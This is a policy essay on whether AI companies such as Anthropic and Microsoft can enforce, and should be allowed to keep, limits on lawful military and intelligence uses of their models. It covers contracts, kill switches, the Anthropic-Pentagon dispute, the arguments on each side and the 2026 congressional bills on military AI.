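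Meta is better placed to enforce a refusal than developers that use permissive licences, because it built its usage policy into Llama's licence. In the sample that Chae and colleagues examined, 17.8% of models had custom licences of this sort. Such a licence should work reasonably well against a company in California, whose lawyers will read it and whose assets a court can reach, but much less well against a military academy in Beijing. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, contrasts open models with closed ones such as GPT-4, whose developers keep strict control over access. A developer that wants to prevent a use by a foreign army therefore has to decide before release, because afterwards it can do little more than object.

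### What a contract could add

When a model stays on a known customer's systems, the contract can require usage reports as well as a promise to respect the developer's restrictions. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, so the Pentagon could send Anthropic monthly totals without revealing any prompts. If the totals rose suddenly, Anthropic would have reason to ask questions. However, Anthropic would still rely on the Pentagon to compile the report, and legitimate work on terrorism might also produce high scores.

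A contract could go further and let an auditor with a security clearance, acceptable to both sides, read a sample of the customer's files and tell the developer only whether the use broke the terms. This would address the main weakness of Microsoft's review without letting the company's employees read intelligence files. Intelligence agencies would be reluctant to agree, and a customer with Israel's bargaining power under Nimbus could refuse.

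Developers can also place their own staff with the customer, as OpenAI does at the Pentagon, but those staff can help to enforce a refusal only if they are willing to report what they see and free to do so. The Microsoft case suggests that contact with the customer is not enough by itself. Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200 and some had served in it, yet the company says it did not know about the surveillance. Staff may also be barred from reporting what they learn. Google's documents on Nimbus describe a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google.

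To improve enforcement, Microsoft is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries and has opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. It is also strengthening the human rights checks it makes before signing national security contracts. These checks may prove the most useful change, because a company that spots a problem before signing does not need to find out later what is in the customer's files.

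Termination works best when the customer depends on a continuing service. On an isolated network, a developer can end the contract and withdraw permission, but the model will keep running until the customer removes it. The developer's main leverage is that it can withhold the next version. This matters because models become outdated within months, although a customer who only wants to sort phone records may be content with an old one.

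### When the off switch is the risk

Customers have good reason to resist some of these remedies, since Microsoft disabled the services it ran for Israel. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic had no means of doing so.

*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) describes this power as a private "kill switch". Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, warns that if companies use it often, security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. The Nimbus contract had addressed the same danger years earlier by requiring the companies to give up this power. Berger nevertheless thinks suppliers may need to act as a check, because courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies. The companies would then have to explain which uses they would refuse to support. Berger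 asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, should also worry about an intelligence unit's use of Word or Excel.

A contract could reduce the danger of a sudden cut-off by requiring notice, a chance to reply and time to find another supplier. Microsoft did something like this when it invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. But notice also gives a customer time to move an archive elsewhere. The right amount probably depends on the use. Cutting off a missile defence system without warning could get people killed, while giving a surveillance programme a month's notice mainly lets it continue for another month.

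No contract can fully satisfy both sides, because whoever controls the computers ultimately decides how the model is used. The arrangement that protected the Pentagon from interference by Anthropic also prevented Anthropic from enforcing its red lines. If OpenAI controls its safeguards in the cloud, as it says, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which could not interfere with a running model, with a supplier that can.

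## Should a company be able to refuse a lawful government use?

People disagree about whether a company that sells a model to a government may forbid lawful uses of it, though hardly anyone argues that a software company must sell to the army at all. A company's ability to block a use does not give it the right to do so.

### The argument from accountability

In April, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems. He wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its announcement, O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority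 in Anthropic case*, argues that private companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war".

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Decisions about the use of force should rest with people whom the public can remove.
2. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not a company's directors.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful operation takes part of the decision away from elected officials.
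4. The supplier therefore holds a private veto over the armed forces, which nobody gave it.

Elections are a weak check on military and intelligence work because much of it is secret, and voters can punish a government only for what they find out about. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the girls' school in Iran. The Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when the article appeared. Elections are an even weaker check on a surveillance programme that nobody has leaked.

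Companies answer to the public even less. Anthropic's customers may have rewarded its refusal, but they were choosing a chatbot, not a defence policy. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites evidence that Anthropic gained financially from refusing. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that the company's app was second in the App Store. This doesn't show that Anthropic refused for the money, but a company guided by its customers' approval will refuse uses they dislike, whether or not those uses are wrong.

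Calling a company's refusal a "veto" is an exaggeration when the government has alternatives, because the refusal takes away one company's product without stopping the operation. Just Security reports a sworn Pentagon statement that Grok had contributed to work in Maven Smart System during the Iran war, which helped the military send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Claude was evidently not the only model that could help with targeting.

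The argument also assumes that someone has established which operations are lawful. For secret programmes, the executive branch's own lawyers often decide this, as with the location data the Pentagon buys without a warrant. A developer that permits every lawful use therefore permits many uses that no court has examined, and neither its own lawyers nor the government's are a substitute for a court.

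### Reasons to let a company refuse

Anthropic's supporters in court came from very different parts of American politics. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) jointly with the EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to file a separate brief in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Anthropic noted in its opening brief that employees of OpenAI and Google, its main competitors, also supported it in a personal capacity.

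All of them supported a company that the government had punished. Someone can oppose the punishment and still think that a supplier should not limit what an army does, so the case for the limits themselves needs other reasons. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang, 2026), written on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, sided with Anthropic but accepted that Congress gave the Pentagon "substantial power" to deal with supply chain risks.

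The simplest argument for allowing refusal is that a seller may choose what it sells. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, considers Anthropic's decision to walk away fully within its rights as a private business. Four trade associations make a related point in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). For over thirty years, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, and these traditionally come with commercial terms. The associations warn that companies will reconsider selling to the government if a dispute over terms can lead to a security designation.

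That is a good argument against the designation, but a weaker one for Anthropic's particular limits. Ordinary commercial terms mostly cover payment, liability, copying and the like, and seldom which missions an army may run. A seller's freedom also has exceptions. CEPA points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel telecoms companies to help it target foreigners abroad. But Congress specified in that law whom the government may compel and for what, whereas the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses came from a memorandum by Hegseth.

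#### The maker's knowledge

A developer also knows things about its model that the customer does not. Amodei said that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and the Internet Governance Project argues that companies often know their systems' risks in more detail than governments do.

However, some failures show up only under the customer's conditions. Just Security reports that in early testing, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A developer might not think to test in snow, so the two sides have reason to share test results before either decides.

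A maker that knows its product has a defect doesn't automatically have the right to forbid a use. An aircraft manufacturer that knows its wings may fail above a certain speed can warn the pilot and leave the decision to the air force. This is acceptable if the pilot bears the risk. It is less acceptable if villagers who have never heard of the manufacturer bear it. A maker that expects its product to kill the wrong people has a strong reason not to supply it for that purpose.

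The argument from knowledge doesn't help much with surveillance, where Anthropic's main fear was that Claude would do the job too well.

#### Laws written for scarce analysts

CEPA illustrates Anthropic's point about outdated surveillance law with the example of a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Such a person would be rare, so the National Security Agency would save them for its most important targets. A model that handles every dialect at once reduces the cost of listening to one more person almost to zero.

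This is a strong reason to change the law. It is less clearly a reason for a company to act as though the law had already changed, since every company can find some law it considers out of date. Anthropic's limits were also not a neutral correction to the law. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. A Canadian whose messages a model reads has the same interest in privacy as an American, but neither company's red line protects Canadians.

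Still, Congress may take a long time to act, and surveillance can cause harm in the meantime. A temporary refusal seems easier to defend than a permanent one, provided the company says what law would satisfy it.

#### A check on abuse

Governments have traditionally needed many people to carry out an abusive order, and some of those people might refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. If a model can do the work of a thousand analysts, a government no longer needs their cooperation, and the developer becomes one of the few parties whose consent it still needs. I think this is the best reason for letting companies refuse.

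The same right would protect refusals that Anthropic's admirers might oppose. A developer with oil companies among its investors could forbid an environmental agency from using its model to look for illegal emissions, and one with a rich owner could forbid a tax office from using its model to look for hidden income. Anyone who defends a right to refuse has to accept some refusals like these or explain who will decide which refusals are good. Such refusals are easier to accept when the agency can buy a similar model elsewhere.

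### Refusing after the customer depends on the product

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but argues that the company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. Thayer, AFPI's senior fellow for AI, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

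The trade associations unintentionally support this point in their brief. To show how much the ban on Claude was harming their members, they explain that companies use Claude to write code at every level of their products. Nobody can cleanly remove that code, and a contractor often cannot tell which lines came from Claude. A customer in that position cannot easily leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

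A customer's dependence on a supplier matters most when the supplier changes its terms. If a developer sells a model without restrictions, waits until the army relies on it and then prohibits some uses, it is exploiting the army's difficulty in leaving. Anthropic's restrictions were there from the start, and it was the customer who asked for new terms.

An old restriction can surprise a customer if its meaning is unclear, as the dispute over Claude's use in an operation abroad suggests. A commander needs to know before an operation whether the supplier will object. It therefore seems fair to hold a supplier to limits that it stated clearly before the sale, and to expect notice and help with the transition if it wants to add any later. The customer should be equally free to end the contract. Rosen lists termination and a new competition among the Pentagon's options, and neither would have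 required it to call Anthropic a security risk.

### When only a few companies can supply the model

A refusal that is harmless in a market with many suppliers can become a veto when there are only a few. In an invented example, if each capable supplier has a 30% chance of refusing a certain use and they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000, with eight suppliers, 9% with two, and 30% with one. Real companies do not decide independently, since they hire from the same pool of engineers and watch their competitors.

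Market concentration also strengthens the case for refusal. If one company refused to supply a tool for tracking dissidents, it would hardly slow down a government that could turn to seven others, but it might prevent the abuse if no other company could supply the tool. A company's refusal is therefore most valuable as a check when it also most threatens elected government, and market structure alone doesn't determine which concern should prevail.

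A government can reduce the danger of depending on one supplier by paying for alternatives, as the Pentagon did in May. If that fails, a legislature could require the company to supply the government, with conditions and compensation. Elected legislators would at least be making that decision openly, unlike a defence official who threatens a company.

The government has market power too. The "any lawful use" clause is meant for every Pentagon contract for AI services, and a developer that dislikes it has no other US military to sell to. The Internet Governance Project adds that a competitor willing to accommodate the government can immediately undercut a company that sets limits. A formal right to refuse may therefore not restrain the government much.

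### Governments other than the United States

The accountability argument depends on elections, so it does not oblige a company to supply an autocracy. Few Americans would object if a company refused to let the Chinese army use its model for something that Chinese law permits. Chinese law requires developers to support the state, so a Chinese developer could not refuse its own government as Anthropic did. A rule that companies must serve all lawful uses everywhere would impose a similar obligation on companies in freer countries.

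Between these cases, a developer has to judge which governments are accountable enough. A company that sells abroad cannot avoid this political judgment, even if it promises its own government never to second-guess an operation.

Elections also do little to protect people who can't vote in them. Palestinians in the West Bank, whose calls Israel's Unit 8200 stored on Microsoft's servers, can't vote in Israeli elections. Iranians had no vote in the United States. The claim that elected officials answer for what they do is much stronger when they harm their own citizens than when they harm foreigners, who bear most of the harm in a war abroad.

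Allied democracies have a different problem. Rosen reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, and warns that Washington's designation raised doubts about whether allies could keep using them. British voters elect the government that wants to use Claude, but have no say over Anthropic or the Pentagon. If private limits on a lawful operation are undemocratic, a foreign government's power to have the software removed should be considered at least as undemocratic. Britain might reasonably want a supplier that it can regulate itself.

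### Red lines or case-by-case decisions

A company that may refuse has to choose between fixed red lines and a balancing test for each request. The Pentagon's complaints about uncertainty are a reason to prefer red lines, because a general can plan around a published rule without telling the developer anything. Under a balancing test, the developer would have to learn about each operation and weigh its benefits, which is much closer to the veto that Hegseth objected to.

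Red lines block good projects, though. Suppose a developer receives 100 requests in some area, of which 50 would do good and 50 would do harm. Under a red line, the developer refuses them all and loses 50 good projects. Reviewers who use a balancing test might wrongly refuse 20% of the good projects and wrongly approve 10% of the harmful ones, so the developer would lose 10 good projects and approve five harmful ones. The red line prevents those five harmful approvals but loses 40 more good projects, so it is better only if approving a harmful project is more than eight times as bad as losing a good one.

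| Requests | Harmful ones wrongly approved | Extra good projects a red line loses | Harmful approvals a red line avoids | The red line is better if a harmful approval is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good, 50 harmful | 10% | 40 | 5 | 8 lost projects |
| 50 good, 50 harmful, under pressure | 40% | 40 | 20 | 2 lost projects |
| 10 good, 90 harmful | 10% | 8 | 9 | About 0.9 lost projects |

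The middle row covers the case where pressure from a powerful customer or a sales target leads reviewers to approve four times as many harmful requests. The figures are again invented, but they suggest that a red line makes sense where there are few good uses, the harms are very serious, or the reviewers' employer badly wants the contract. Military surveillance of a country's own residents probably meets all three conditions. Missile defence has too many good uses for a red line.

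Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons is less suited to being a red line than its restriction on surveillance, because it depends on how reliable the models are. The company could instead say which test results would change its mind. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin takes roughly this approach. According to Just Security, the bill would require proof that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained human operators.

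A company that voluntarily draws a red line to resist pressure can also erase it, as Google did after less than seven years. Because Google's list was public, deleting it was a visible change, and journalists and senators asked why. If Google had used only a balancing test since 2018, its reviewers could have grown gradually more lenient about weapons without changing a word of the principles. A company could make its commitment firmer by promising a notice period before any change, or by writing the limit into contracts that it can't amend alone.

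### Limits set by legislatures

Rosen rejects the choice between the company and the Pentagon. Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI, and that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, in private and without oversight from Congress. Directive 3000.09 is only internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

A statute would answer the main objection to corporate limits, because elected legislators would write it. It would also bind every supplier and the Pentagon, so no developer could win a contract by offering to ignore it. But Congress is slow, and a majority can authorise an abuse that a company might have refused to support.

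#### What Congress has already enacted

Existing statutes mostly require the Pentagon to report what it does. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress, with reasons, within 30 days of waiving the directive's review of an autonomous weapon, so Congress may not learn of a waiver until after it has been granted. Earlier acts require a briefing on any change to the directive and annual reports on the approval of such weapons.

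The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

#### The bills of 2026

Senators proposed much stricter rules after the Anthropic dispute. Just Security compares six bills, whose main provisions are as follows:

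| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons that use AI |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A human commander has the final say; records of targeting decisions; protection for whistleblowers |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on three military uses, including nuclear launch |
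| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Bans on nuclear launch, domestic surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Design, testing and training that keep people in control of force |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and judgment of military personnel |

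Gizmodo reports that Schiff's bill would also prohibit some uses of AI in mass surveillance, and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* describes Gillibrand's proposed bans. Together, the bills cover both uses that Anthropic refused. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, justifies a statutory red line on the grounds that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits" of letting AI make them.

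None of the six appears to have become law on its own, but parts of them entered the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June largely follows the Coons and Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Republican majority accepted the committee's text, even though Democrats had written most of the bills it drew on.

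The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so it wanted to regulate these weapons rather than prevent them. The committee's text would create a register of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

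The rules may extend beyond weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for its article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon would also need some governance for the AI systems that help it plan strikes. Such governance would cover the kind of work Claude did in Iran, which neither of Anthropic's red lines forbade.

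The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. This gap is serious because better technology may eventually resolve concerns about unreliable weapons but will make surveillance easier. Just Security also finds that none of the bills specifies how much time an operator needs to judge a target properly.

Outside groups pressed Congress to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked both armed services committees to guarantee that service members make the final decision on using lethal autonomous weapons, and cited Vice President JD Vance's calls for humans to keep making life-and-death decisions. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to put strong limits in the bill.

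The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July, according to Campbell's *GOP Rep. Called Israeli–U.S. Defense Tech Integration “Dangerous”* (2026). A later House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on 8 December, the date it carries. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

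#### What a statute would leave to companies

The safeguards Just Security identifies in the bills are human judgment, training, testing, monitoring and bans on particular uses. They do not include a supplier's right to keep its own limits on use. The Internet Governance Project wants the law to protect companies from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands. Such a law could let the Pentagon drop a supplier over its terms but forbid it from retaliating against the supplier's other business. That would be consistent with AFPI's view that a company may decline to sell.

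Corporate refusals would still be necessary even under a good statute. If Congress required a commander's approval for every autonomous attack but allowed the military to analyse location data it had bought, a developer would have to decide whether to let the military use its model to search the movements of everyone in Tulsa.
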